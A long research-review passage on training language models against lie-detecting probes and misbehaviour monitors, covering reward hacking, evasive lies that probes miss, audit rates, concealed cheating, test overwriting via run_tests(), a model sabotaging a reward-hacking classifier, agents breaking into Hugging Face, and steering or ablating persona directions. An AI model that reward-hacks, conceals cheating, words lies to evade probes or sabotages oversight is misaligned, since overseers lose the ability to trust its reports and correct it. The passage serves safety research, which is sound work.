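The truth always earns 1. Lying therefore pays only if *x* is below one third.

In the experiment, *x* is the chance that the probe flags the lie. If the policy had told the same kinds of lies as the dataset contains, lying would have earned 0.29 on average with a probe whose TPR is 57%, much less than telling the truth. At a TPR of 70%, lying would have earned −0.1. Yet the policy trained with the 57% probe lied almost constantly, which suggests that it had found lies that the probe flags less than a third of the time.

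However, the ordinary reward model learns from comparisons between answers, not from the rewards themselves. If it could not tell flagged lies from missed ones, it would favour lying once the labels preferred the lie in more than half of the pairs, which happens at a TPR below about 38%. That threshold is still well below the TPR at which the models became dishonest.

The lies themselves support the same conclusion. In one test case, the model runs a virtual museum whose exhibit praises a company for an invented environmental achievement, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified it. The probe assigns a lie probability above 0.999 to the dataset's lie, a plain yes. It does the same for a Russian translation and a version in rhyming verse, so an unusual format alone is not enough to lower this probe's score. A model trained with GRPO instead answered that the exhibit drew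 on publicly available reports and needed no independent verification. The probe gave this evasive falsehood a lie probability of 0.00064. Cundy and Gleave also got the probability down to 0.07 by writing their own lie with words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately".

Many of the GRPO model's lies scored below the threshold but still far above the dataset's truthful answers, which can score as low as one in a hundred million. A developer who lowered the threshold after training could catch many of these lies, but with more false alarms.

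### What kept the other models honest

Even with a very accurate probe, telling lies that the probe misses still earns the most reward. The models trained with such probes were probably honest because the reward model had too few examples of missed lies to learn what they look like. Out of 58,500 lies, a probe with a true positive rate of 90% misses 5,850, while one with a rate of 57% misses about 25,000.

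To test this, the researchers trained a second reward model directly on the rewards of +2, +1 and −1, which makes learning easier. It recognized about 70% of missed lies when the probe's TPR was around 60%, about 35% at a TPR of 88% and almost none near 100%. As expected, training with this better reward model required a more accurate probe, with the switch to honesty coming at a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same comparison. The 60% figure is lower than the 70 to 75% given for the main experiments, so the exact switching point is uncertain.

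Cundy and Gleave doubt that recognition fully explains the rise in lying. As the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the second reward model recognized rose only from about 35% to 55%, but the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to 90%. That jump is not very surprising, though, because a policy that maximizes reward can switch almost completely to lying once the best lie it can find earns slightly more reward than the truth.

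Protection that depends on a shortage of examples may weaken as models improve. The researchers expect larger reward models to need fewer missed lies to learn which lies a probe misses. But they also found that probes work better on larger models, with AUROC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. They trained policies only up to 8 billion parameters and saw no clear trend, so it is uncertain which effect would be stronger.

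The other protection was KL regularization, with strength β. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, a large β brought deception close to zero. When β fell below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a β of 0.001, the answers collapsed into a template that opened with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest", followed by a vague phrase from the background information. β mattered much less with a probe that caught 91% of lies. With a probe of similar accuracy, it made no clear difference to DPO, where deception stayed below 10% even at very low β.

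The KL penalty encourages honesty only because the reference model is already fairly honest. It would keep a model just as close to a dishonest reference. Developers of reasoning models have also been using smaller and smaller values of β, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the penalty strength they needed is practical for the largest models.

### Saving money by skipping the reviewer

Reviewing flagged answers on this scale is a lot of work. Given 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, a detector that flags 80% of the lies and 1% of the truthful answers would send reviewers 48,600 answers, of which only 600 would be false alarms.

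A variant called SOLiD-Defer gives every flagged answer −1 without any review. Because the simulated reviewers never make mistakes, the two methods label every lie the same way and differ only on those 600 honest answers. SOLiD-Defer is a form of direct reward, since the flag itself sets the label. In preliminary GRPO runs at TPRs between 50% and 90%, its results were similar to the full method's.

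At TPRs between 90% and 100%, however, lying became more common again. A very high TPR requires a low threshold (to catch more than 99% of lies, this probe had to flag over 10% of honest answers). Under SOLiD-Defer, some honest answers then lose reward while others do not, and the reward model can learn from the difference what the probe responds to. Full review removes this signal by giving all honest answers the same reward. Correcting false alarms may therefore also protect the detector a little, by keeping the reward model from learning part of the detector's boundary. This is tentative, because much of the increase in lying came from one policy trained at a TPR of 95%.

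The researchers recommend a true positive rate (TPR) above 90% on relevant data, off-policy training, strong regularization to a trusted and honest model, and extra held-out monitoring to check whether the policy has adapted. The TPR is hard to verify in advance. They trained their probe on the same kind of examples it later labeled, whereas the out-of-domain probe in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments caught only 51% of cheats. DolusChat also does not measure how useful an answer is. Developers keep cheap raters because they can tell a good honest answer from a poor one, and this experiment could not show how much of that benefit remains.

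### Auditing cases the detector did not flag

A developer can close part of the gap by sending reviewers a random share *a* of the unflagged cases. If the detector flags a lie with probability *d*, the chance that someone reviews it becomes

*x = d + (1 − d)a*

Lying is no longer advantageous when *x* exceeds one third. If a lie always escapes the detector, *d* is zero and *x* equals *a*, so the developer has to audit more than a third of unflagged cases. The required audit rate falls quickly if the detector catches some of the lies.

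| Chance that the detector flags the lie | Share of unflagged cases to audit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 5% |
| Above 33% | 0% |

Every lie that the detector misses has the same chance of being audited, however well the model words it. The model could make such a lie less likely to be caught only by influencing the random draw or fooling the reviewer.

Random review is usually less efficient than review guided by a detector, but not always. Cundy and Gleave compared the two for 120,000 answers, including the reviews needed to collect lies for training the probe. When half of the answers are lies, SOLiD with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% needs 54,600 reviews. The same number of random reviews would cover 45.5% of all answers and reduce the average reward for a lie to 0.64, which is less than the reward for an honest answer, even without a detector.

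The detector is more valuable when lies are rare. If 10% of answers are lies, the developer needs 30,000 reviews just to find 3,000 lies for training the probe. A rougher probe trained on 300 lies, with the same TPR and an FPR of 5%, reduces the total to 18,000 reviews. If reviewers spread those 18,000 reviews at random, a lie gets an average reward of 1.55, so training encourages lying. With the rough probe, the average reward for a lie is −0.4.

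The −0.4 figure assumes the model does not adapt. A lie that always escapes the probe earns the full 2 under SOLiD, compared with 1.55 under random review. Detector-guided review is therefore much better against ordinary lies but somewhat worse against the lies the model is likely to learn in training. This is a reason to reserve part of the review budget for random audits.

The developer can also reduce the share of unflagged cases it must audit by punishing confirmed lies more. If a caught lie earns −*P*, lying stops being the better strategy once *x* exceeds 1/(2 + *P*). With *P* = 8, auditing just over 10% is enough. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model of training in which some tasks have no honest solution. Penalising flagged cases can eliminate concealed cheating on those tasks only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more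 often than honest behaviour. Even then, the penalty in the paper's example has to be more than 8.7 times the reward. With random audits, the reviewers have to meet this condition by judging lies to be false more often than they do true answers.

Auditing the dataset in SOLiD would train the reward model to give lower scores to the lies the detector missed there. But labeling ends before GRPO starts, so the policy can still produce new lies that the detector would miss. To deter those, the developer would have to audit the policy's own answers during training and keep updating the reward model.

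Not all audits need to be random. Since the deceptive GRPO model's answers often scored higher than honest ones, extra reviews of cases just below the threshold would probably have caught many of its lies. But always reviewing a band of scores effectively lowers the threshold, and training can push lies below the new one too. A signal unrelated to the probe could help choose other cases. In January 2026, OpenAI described using reasoning models to detect subtle signs in users' reactions that something had gone wrong in a conversation, even when the users hadn't noticed. This check might also miss lies that please the user.

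### Reviewers' mistakes and what reviewers should see

Real reviewers miss some lies and condemn some honest answers. Suppose they recognize a share *s* of the lies they read and wrongly condemn a share *e* of the truthful answers. For a lie that always escapes the detector, honesty pays more (ignoring the few honest answers that the detector flags) when

*a(3s − 2e) > 1*

With perfect reviewers, this again gives the one-third rule. If reviewers catch 80% of lies and mistake 5% of honest answers for lies, the required audit share rises to 43%. If they catch only half of the lies, it rises to 71%. Reviewers who catch a third of lies or fewer cannot make honesty earn more reward than lying, even if they review everything.

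This calculation treats the mistakes as random. If reviewers consistently miss one kind of lie, such as a misleading summary of a document too long for them to read, that kind earns +2 even when they review it. Training would reinforce it just as it would reinforce lies in a detector's blind spot, and the model would become good at deceiving people as well as probes. Larger penalties don't help with lies that nobody recognizes. They also make wrongful verdicts more harmful, especially if these fall mainly on one kind of honest answer, such as a true but surprising claim.

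Whether reviewers should see the detector's score depends on what the developer wants from them. A reviewer who sees a high score may just agree with it. Of the 218 flagged attempts in the earlier example, 98 were honest. A reviewer who judged independently with a 5% error rate would wrongly label about five of these dishonest. One who followed the flag half the time and judged independently otherwise would mislabel about 51. If reviewers always follow the flag, the method becomes SOLiD-Defer, except that the developer is also paying reviewers.

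Even without seeing the score, a reviewer who knows that a case was flagged can infer that it is more likely to be a lie. In the same example, 55% of flagged attempts are lies, compared with 0.8% of the rest. Taking this into account may make the reviewer's verdicts more accurate, but they then partly depend on the detector's output, so the developer can no longer use them as an independent check of the detector. The developer can avoid this by mixing flagged and randomly chosen cases in one queue without marking which is which.

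For long transcripts, there is a good argument for showing reviewers the detector's scores. A reviewer may overlook one false sentence among thousands, and a probe that scores each token can point to it. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to record a first verdict without seeing the scores, then see the highest-scoring passages and record a second verdict. The developer can use the second verdict as the label and the first to measure the detector's accuracy.

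### When there are more flags than reviewers

Full deterrence by audit requires many reviews. In the example of 10,000 attempts, auditing a third of the 9,782 unflagged attempts would take about 3,260 reviews, 15 times the number of flagged attempts. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs used 150,000 episodes each, so auditing at that rate during training would take about 50,000 reviews per run.

Smaller audits can still measure what the detector misses. The unflagged attempts contain 80 lies, so a random audit of 100 of these attempts has a 44% chance of finding no lies. Auditing about 365 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Many developers can afford an audit of that size and, unlike a falling number of flags, it can show whether undetected lies remain.

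A backlog of flagged cases can make lying more rewarding than telling the truth. Suppose the detector catches 90% of lies, but reviewers have time for only a third of the flagged cases and the rest keep their original labels. Then *x* is 30% and the average lie earns a reward of 1.1, which is more than the truth earns, even though the model has not learned to evade detection. The developer could treat the unreviewed flags as confirmed, which is direct reward, or drop those cases from the update, which is screening. Dropping them seems the better default, because it removes the reward for the lie without punishing honest work. But dropping cases also causes problems when there are too many flags, as in the screening runs where the detector flagged most of the attempts.

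Companies can also have automated reviewers screen flagged cases before people see them. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally human response. Automated screening saves human time, but if a case must pass every stage to reach a person, each stage adds to the number of real cases missed. If four automated stages each forward 90% of the real cases they receive, people see only about 66% of the real cases.

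### Leaving the reward unchanged

A developer can also have people investigate flagged cases without changing any label. According to Hochberg, who cites the October post, OpenAI keeps samples in training after its misalignment monitors flag them and leaves their reinforcement-learning rewards unchanged, because changing the rewards could select for concealed misbehaviour.

This practice corresponds to the no-intervention row in the table of ten attempts. It protects the monitor, because the update puts no selection pressure on it. But the update also reinforces the cheating that the monitor has caught, so the developer needs another way to stop the cheating.

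One way to respond to a cheat is to fix whatever let it earn a reward. Another is to change the graders, which are separate from the monitors. Hochberg reports that OpenAI began expanding its graders after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so that they judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. The graders can also reward a model for pointing out that a task is broken, asking what the task means, or stopping without doing harm. If the graders lower the reward for misbehaviour they detect, the model is under pressure to evade detection, as with any other penalty, but the pressure is to evade the graders and not directly the monitors. The monitors stay reliable only if the tricks that fool the graders don't also fool the monitors. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, evasion learned against one text monitor also worked against three others.

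Rewarding honest reports creates a new job for reviewers. In Hochberg's model, a report that a task cannot be solved earns *r*, the developer checks a share *σ* of such reports, and a report that turns out to be false earns nothing. If the model believes that the task is unsolvable with probability *w*, a report earns on average

*r[1 − σ(1 − w)]*

With *r* = 1 and a fifth of reports checked, the expected reward at even odds is 0.9 for a report and at most 0.5 for honest work, so the model will give up on many tasks it could have solved. Checking more reports discourages this, but checking too many can again make concealed cheating the better option on tasks where the model is unsure. The right share to check depends on the expected reward for concealed cheating, which the developer can't work out from the monitor's flags alone.

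Keeping monitors out of the reward also takes discipline across many training runs. After accidentally grading chains of thought, OpenAI kept its policy against doing so and said it was working on better internal processes to prevent a repeat.

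## Training on behaviour that the detector helped to find

A developer who keeps a detector out of the reward can still act on what it finds. People read the flagged episodes to find out what the model is doing and why that earns a reward. They then write a test for that behaviour, fix the task that rewarded it, or write examples of what the model should have done. These changes apply to every episode, including those the detector missed, whereas a human verdict on a flagged case applies only to that case.

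### One coding case, from flag to hidden tests

In the coding environment of Wong and colleagues, a model can cheat by defining its own version of run_tests(), the function that is meant to check its solution. Suppose a probe flags a response whose run_tests() contains only "pass", a Python statement that does nothing. A reviewer sees that the solution is wrong but earned the full reward. The reviewer then runs the solution against the real tests in a separate process, where the model's code can't replace them, and it fails. The developer can now detect this kind of cheating without the probe, by checking whether a response passes its own tests but fails the real ones.

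Applying this check to earlier episodes may turn up other versions of the cheat. Wong and colleagues saw models hard-code a few test cases, write tests that agreed with their own wrong answers, print results without comparing them to anything, and define a comparison function that never reported a mismatch. A probe might catch some of these and miss others. But they all depend on replacing run_tests(), so none of them earns a reward if the developer always runs the real tests in a separate process. Renaming the function would not be enough if the prompt still gave its name, because the model could define a function with the new name.

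The agent might next cheat without changing the tests. For example, one of the problems asks for the median of two sorted arrays and gives two examples, with the answers 2.0 and 2.5. A program that recognises those two inputs and returns their answers will pass any test taken from the examples. In Hochberg's hypothetical case, the developer therefore makes the test files read-only, scores solutions on tests the agent never sees, and removes problems that have no solution.

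Wong and colleagues also trained models in a version of their environment without the loophole, which shows what a complete repair would achieve. Models trained with a penalty from a text monitor were only slightly better at coding than the original model and far worse than the models trained without the loophole. The researchers conclude that monitoring is no substitute for designing the environment carefully. However, they knew exactly what the loophole was, and there seems to be no published case of a probe leading developers to a flaw that they then repaired.

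Finding a loophole requires a much less sensitive detector than deterring its use. Suppose a model exploits a loophole in 50 of 10,000 episodes, and the detector has an independent 10% chance of flagging each of the 50. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If the false positive rate is 1%, reviewers would have to sort about five real cases from about 100 false alarms. But once they understood one real case, fixing the loophole would remove the reward from all 50 episodes. A penalty based on the same detector would leave about 45 of them with their full reward.

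For misbehaviour with no single flaw behind it, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, then deriving principles that would rule out the whole class, including versions that are harder to catch. The developer can then have the model criticise and revise its own answers against those principles, and fine-tune it on the revisions. The essay also suggests having the model review a finished attempt, along with the grader's output, and consider how it could have served the user better. A copy of the model writes a new answer with that reflection in its prompt, and the original model trains on the answer without seeing the reflection. The essay predicts that such methods would produce less hidden misbehaviour than a penalty would, but reports no experiment comparing them.

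### A model of three responses to cheating

Hochberg compares a penalty with two alternatives in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning. An agent faces a series of tasks, some of which have no honest solution. On each task it can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task cannot be solved. Success adds 1 to the agent's net reward. Honest work on a solvable task subtracts *e*, any cheating subtracts *k*, and concealment subtracts a further *c*. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with a lower probability *d*ₖ. The agent assigns probability *w* to the task being unsolvable. The average net reward for honest work is therefore (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*) however the developer responds to cheating, while the averages for the other three actions depend on that response.

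| Developer's response | Overt cheating | Concealed cheating | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − *k* | 1 − *c* − *k* | 0 |
| Penalty | 1 − *d*ₒ − *k* | 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k* | 0 |
| No reward for cheating | −*k* | −*c* − *k* | 0 |
| Penalty and rewarded reports | 1 − *d*ₒ − *k* | 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k* | *r*[1 − *σ*(1 − *w*)] |

The only penalty here is the loss of the reward when the monitor detects a cheat. In the last column, the developer checks a share *σ* of reports, and each report receives a reward *r* unless the developer checks it and finds it false.

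Under a penalty, concealed cheating earns more than overt cheating when 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k* exceeds 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*, which simplifies to

*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*

Concealing the cheating therefore raises expected reward if it lowers the chance of detection by more than the reward lost by concealing it. In that case, the penalty stops cheating on unsolvable tasks only if concealed cheating has a lower expected reward than giving up, which requires *d*ₖ > 1 − *c* − *k*.

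Hochberg's numerical example sets *e* = 0.05, *k* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.02. The monitor detects 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. A report earns 1, and the developer checks a fifth of reports. In this table the agent knows which tasks it can solve.

| Action | No response | Penalty | No reward for cheating | Penalty and rewarded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
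| Giving up, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The penalty works on solvable tasks, where honest work earns 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.87. On unsolvable tasks, concealed cheating becomes the best option, and the monitor would have to catch more than 97% of it to change that. An agent that is unsure whether it can solve a task will cheat and conceal it once *w*, the probability that it can't, exceeds 1 − 0.87/0.95, or about 8%.

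Hochberg models the change over time by assuming that an action becomes more common in proportion to its current frequency and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In the example, 30% of tasks are unsolvable. By the end of the run, the agent cheats on nearly all of these, but the monitor flags 3% of episodes, down from 29%, so a developer watching only the flags would think the penalty had worked.

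Removing the reward for all cheating also removes the incentive to conceal it, because a concealed cheat then earns 0.02 less than an overt one. On unsolvable tasks, overt cheating can still decline very slowly, since it earns −0.01 and giving up earns 0. At the example's learning rate, overt cheating takes about 92 units of time to halve relative to giving up, whereas concealed cheating needed only 5 to overtake overt cheating after the penalty. Flags could therefore stay high long after a successful repair. In GRPO, overt cheating might not decline at all on these tasks, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns zero. That is a good reason to remove unsolvable tasks as well as repair the tests.

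### Paying for honest reports

A developer often can't tell which tasks are unsolvable. Hochberg notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were attempting a benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Rewarding an honest report gives a model a better option than cheating on such a task.

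In the numerical example, the reward for a report must exceed 0.87, which is what concealed cheating earns. Three monitors that fail independently would together catch 27% of concealed cheating, which would lower this threshold to 0.70. The developer must also check more than 5% of reports, or the agent will report tasks that it knows it can solve.

The checking rate is harder to choose when the agent is unsure whether the task can be solved. If the developer checks 20% of reports, concealed cheating is still the agent's best option when it puts the chance that the task is unsolvable between 8% and 35%. If the developer checks 10%, the agent starts reporting when it puts that chance at about 5%, so it gives up on many tasks it could have solved. If the developer checks 14%, the agent works honestly up to a chance of 8% and reports above that, with no range in which it conceals cheating.

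The order of the changes matters too. Hochberg simulated the training of a small neural network that used the same weights for solvable and unsolvable tasks. When the penalty and the reward for reports began together, 50 of 100 runs were still concealing their cheating after 8,000 updates, compared with 4 of 100 when each kind of task had its own network. This is probably because most tasks were solvable, so training against false reports on those tasks discouraged reports in general. When the reward for reports began before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting.

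Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether these payoff conditions hold in language-model training. The amounts that the payoff model subtracts for cheating and concealment are particularly hard to interpret there, because a reward for passing tests normally subtracts nothing for either. The payoff model is more useful for showing which incentives change under each response than for predicting what share of episodes will contain cheating.

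A related experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) does use language models. Two small models judged programs, half of which contained a deliberate bug. Answering "correct" earned a reward of *b* with no check. Answering "buggy" earned *r*, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. A model that bluffed by calling a buggy program correct therefore always earned *b*. If the model finds a valid input with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so the model should stay honest when *pr/b* is greater than 1.

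Across seven combinations of model and task, no run above that ratio ended in near-universal bluffing. But just above it, the coding models at first lost almost all their honesty and were still recovering when training ended. Training on correct programs, where the right answer was "correct", had also made the models more likely to call buggy programs correct. This resembles the spillover in Hochberg's simulated network, though it involved no monitor and no penalty for cheating.

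Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily caused the opposite problem. Before reinforcement learning, the two coding models recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct. These figures barely changed at a ratio of 2, but at a ratio of 3 they fell to 45% and 52% by the end of training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact limits on the ratio are uncertain.

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a reward for admitting ignorance on school mathematics problems, of which the model could answer about 70%. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost points. When the penalty for a wrong answer was about nine times the reward for a correct one, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. When the penalty was about three times the reward, the model kept answering. The larger penalty produced the false-report problem in a real language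 model, which claimed not to know the answers to most of the problems it could solve. This would not have required random checks, only a safe option that earned more on average than trying.

### Loopholes that nobody finds

This method can still put pressure on the detector, even though the detector does not score episodes under the repaired reward. Whether it does depends on what the missed cheats have in common with the flagged ones. In the earlier group of ten attempts, removing the reward from all three cheats gave each an advantage of −0.2. Suppose instead that the two flagged cheats overwrite the tests, the missed one exploits another flaw, and the developer repairs only the first flaw. Three of the ten attempts now earn a reward, so the missed cheat has an advantage of +0.7 and the flagged ones have −0.3, the same as under a penalty on flagged cheats.

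The repair still removes the incentive to disguise this cheat. Under a penalty, an attempt that overwrites the tests keeps its reward if the detector misses it, so training favours disguise. After the repair, overwriting the tests earns nothing, even if the detector misses it. But training also favours loopholes that the detector doesn't reveal over those it does. Hochberg accepts this limit, noting that because developers repair the flaws their monitors reveal, repair may favour cheating that the monitors miss.

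Repeated rounds of flagging and repair won't remove loopholes that the detector can never reveal. If an environment has ten loopholes and the detector can reveal eight, the other two will account for all the remaining cheating once those eight are repaired. The falling number of flags would still look like progress. The developer also needs a way to look for loopholes that doesn't start from the detector, such as auditing the environments or reading randomly chosen episodes.

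Users' reactions are another independent source. OpenAI can search them with reasoning models, as Sheahan describes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026). This method works after release, so it would reveal little about a cheat that occurs only in automated training tasks. It is better suited to problems that users can notice, such as unhelpful or misleading answers.

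### Fixes that don't reach the rest of the behaviour

A repair can also come too late. In a 2025 study that Hochberg summarises, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about how to cheat and then trained them in real coding environments used for Claude. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways too. When the researchers asked the model in the main experiment to write a classifier to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

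Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made these models behave well in chat-like evaluations, but they remained misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer who found the problem in chat, wrote corrected chat answers and tested the result in chat would have thought the problem was fixed. The detector could make this worse, because the examples it flags determine which settings the developer thinks to cover. Corrected examples should therefore include tasks unlike those the detector first flagged, especially tasks in which the model uses tools or works for many steps.

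MacDiarmid and colleagues got a better result by using a classifier to penalize the cheating itself during the original training. This prevented both the cheating and its spread to other behaviour. The cheats were blatant and easy to detect, which is when a penalty should work best, so the result does not contradict the case for repairing tasks. It does suggest that acting before cheating becomes established matters more than the choice between the two methods. Repairing a task stops future rewards for the cheat but does not undo what the model learned from earlier rewards.

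### Effects on reasoning and on activations

Training on outputs alone can also make a model's reasoning look safer, as noted earlier, and the policy gradient shows one way this happens. Let *z* be the model's reasoning, *y* its answer and *P(y)* a penalty that depends on the answer alone. For each sampled response, the penalty adds this to the policy-gradient update:

−*P(y)* [∇ log *π(z)* + ∇ log *π(y | z)*]

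The second term makes a penalized answer less likely after that reasoning. The first term makes the reasoning less likely too, even though the penalty was not based on it. Reasoning that openly discusses a cheat tends to come before answers that mention it, so training discourages both. Learning to produce safe-looking answers can also carry over into safe-looking reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

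Researchers measured this spillover in a task where Qwen3-8B could reliably find the correct answer only by reading the script that checked answers. They penalized outputs that mentioned the script. The model still nearly always submitted the correct answer, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. Combining two changes, removing the first term from the update and using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, prevented the spillover while keeping the reward high. In a question-answering task with hints, the same combination left the reward close to zero.

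In that task, the model had to read the script to succeed, so the penalty could hide the behaviour but not remove the reason for it. When a developer repairs the task instead, a model that stops cheating also has less cheating to mention. The spillover is more worrying when a developer trains on corrected answers or penalizes suspicious wording but leaves the loophole open.

No experiment seems to have measured a lie detector's accuracy before and after developers repaired a task it had helped them find. The nearest evidence comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, who also trained models on a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Training again rewarded an unchecked answer, this time that the statement did follow. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a linear probe that distinguished statements that followed from those that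 didn't. They did not use the probe in training.

In ten runs that ended in bluffing, the probe still separated statements that followed from those that did not, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original threshold, it classified 55–98% of the statements that did not follow as following, the same false answer the models had learned to give. A monitor that kept this threshold would have failed on the cases where the models were bluffing. In runs that ended honest, the probe's accuracy at the same threshold was 91–99.6%. The probe could therefore be least reliable when a repair has failed.

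Ordinary fine-tuning can have similar effects. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for four properties to two open models, fine-tuned the models with LoRA without using the probes, and then tested the same probes again. Depending on the fine-tuning method, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of the comparisons. The drop varied with the property and the training data. Probes for harmful requests lost accuracy mainly after safety training and very little after training on privacy. Probes related to refusal stayed fairly accurate even after training on refusals, so training on a behaviour does not always make its detector unreliable.

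The information was usually still in the model's activations. In a sample of these cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also ran unlabelled text through the old and new models and used the paired activations to fit a map from the new model's activations back to the old ones. With this map, the original probes worked well enough again in all 111 cases that needed repair. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) similarly reports that probes fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps and that a fitted map restored them in all nine cases tested. Duan did not test deception probes or reinforcement learning, so this remedy may not work as well for a lie detector.

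Wong and colleagues found no drift in their screened runs, even when the model learned to cheat. But the other results show that a probe can become unreliable even if training never uses its score, because the model's activations have changed. A developer who repairs a task should therefore recalibrate the probe before treating a fall in flags as evidence that the cheating has stopped.

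## Removing or adding internal directions during training

A developer can also use an internal direction, such as one found by a probe, to alter the model's activations during training without scoring any response. Concept ablation removes the direction from the activations so that later layers cannot use it. Preventative steering adds the direction for an unwanted trait, which reduces the training pressure on the weights to produce that trait themselves. In both methods, the developer stops altering the activations after training and deploys the model without the intervention.

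### What each intervention does to the gradient

Let *h* be the activation at some layer and *v* a direction of length 1. During training, ablation replaces *h* with

*h′ = h − (h · v)v*

This leaves the activation with no component along *v*. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches *h* also has no component along *v*, so the loss no longer pushes the activation in either direction along *v*.

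Preventative steering instead uses

*h′ = h + αv*

where *α* sets the strength. Because *αv* is a constant, the gradient passes back to *h* unchanged. What differs is the point at which training computes it, since the later layers now receive an activation that already contains the trait.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, malice and coding skill, so that *v* = (1, 0). The model starts at (0, 1). The training data contain skilled code and malicious remarks, so the loss is half the squared distance between *h′* and (2, 3). The last column shows the final value of *h* after the developer removes the intervention.

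| Intervention | What the later layers receive | Where *h* settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | (*h*₁, *h*₂) | (2, 3) |
| Ablation | (0, *h*₂) | (0, 3) |
| Steering, *α* = 2 | (*h*₁ + 2, *h*₂) | (0, 3) |
| Steering, *α* = 3 | (*h*₁ + 3, *h*₂) | (−1, 3) |
| Steering, *α* = −2 | (*h*₁ − 2, *h*₂) | (4, 3) |

Ablation and steering with *α* = 2 both produce a skilled model without malice. With steering, the loss falls to zero because the vector supplies exactly the malice needed to fit the data, but under ablation the later layers never receive that malice and the loss stays at 2. A real model has many more directions and could reduce the remaining loss by representing malice along one of them.

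### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to counter emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that training on narrow bad data can cause. In the main task, the training data was programs with unmarked security flaws. They found candidate directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, and with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then interpreted the candidates and chose which to ablate.

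Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that ablating the principal-component directions during training reduced misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, measured with the ablation switched off. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) says the method gives a better trade-off between safety and performance on these two models, but notes that someone must interpret features again for each new model.

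Drake and Eberstadt's own experiments suggest why ablation worked on insecure code. They steered Qwen2.5-32B along an internal direction for a misaligned persona and measured the change in training loss. Moving towards the persona reduced the loss on insecure code more than on secure code, while a random direction made almost no difference. Adopting the persona was therefore an easy way to fit the data. With LoRA fine-tuning, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With fine-tuning of all the weights on the same data, only 0.3% were, and steering the resulting model along the persona direction barely changed the loss. The model could evidently learn to write insecure code without the persona, so ablation only had to remove an easier way to learn it.

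### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors. To build a vector, they have the model answer questions with instructions to show either a trait or its opposite. They use a judge model to keep only the answers that show the instructed behavior, then take the difference between the two sets' average activations. Their main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

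Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, repeated the method on Qwen2.5-7B with the original training data. After ordinary fine-tuning on a mildly evil dataset, the model scored 34.3 out of 100 for evil, and steering with *α* = 2 reduced this to 1.3. Their *α* is not comparable with the one in the table because they do not scale the vector to length 1. On a more extreme dataset, the same steering reduced the score from 91.7 to 33.3, and *α* = 9 reduced it to 2.8.

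Strong steering also blocks harmless learning. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil responses in capital letters, a model trained on them without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, but a model steered with *α* = 2 wrote only 50.8% in capitals. In the two-dimensional example, steering would have left a habit unrelated to malice intact. Real traits that appear in the same responses are evidently harder to separate.

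The usual explanation of preventative steering, that the vector supplies the trait and leaves the weights nothing to learn, must be incomplete. Grant and colleagues found that the vector reduced the training loss most at *α* = 0.75. At *α* = 2 the loss was higher than without steering, yet the protection kept improving. Steering at useful strengths therefore resembles the *α* = 3 row in the table, where the vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Measurements of the trained models are consistent with this. With the vector removed, the steered model's activations were 7.0 units lower along the evil direction than the original model's, while the undefended model's were 5.7 units higher.

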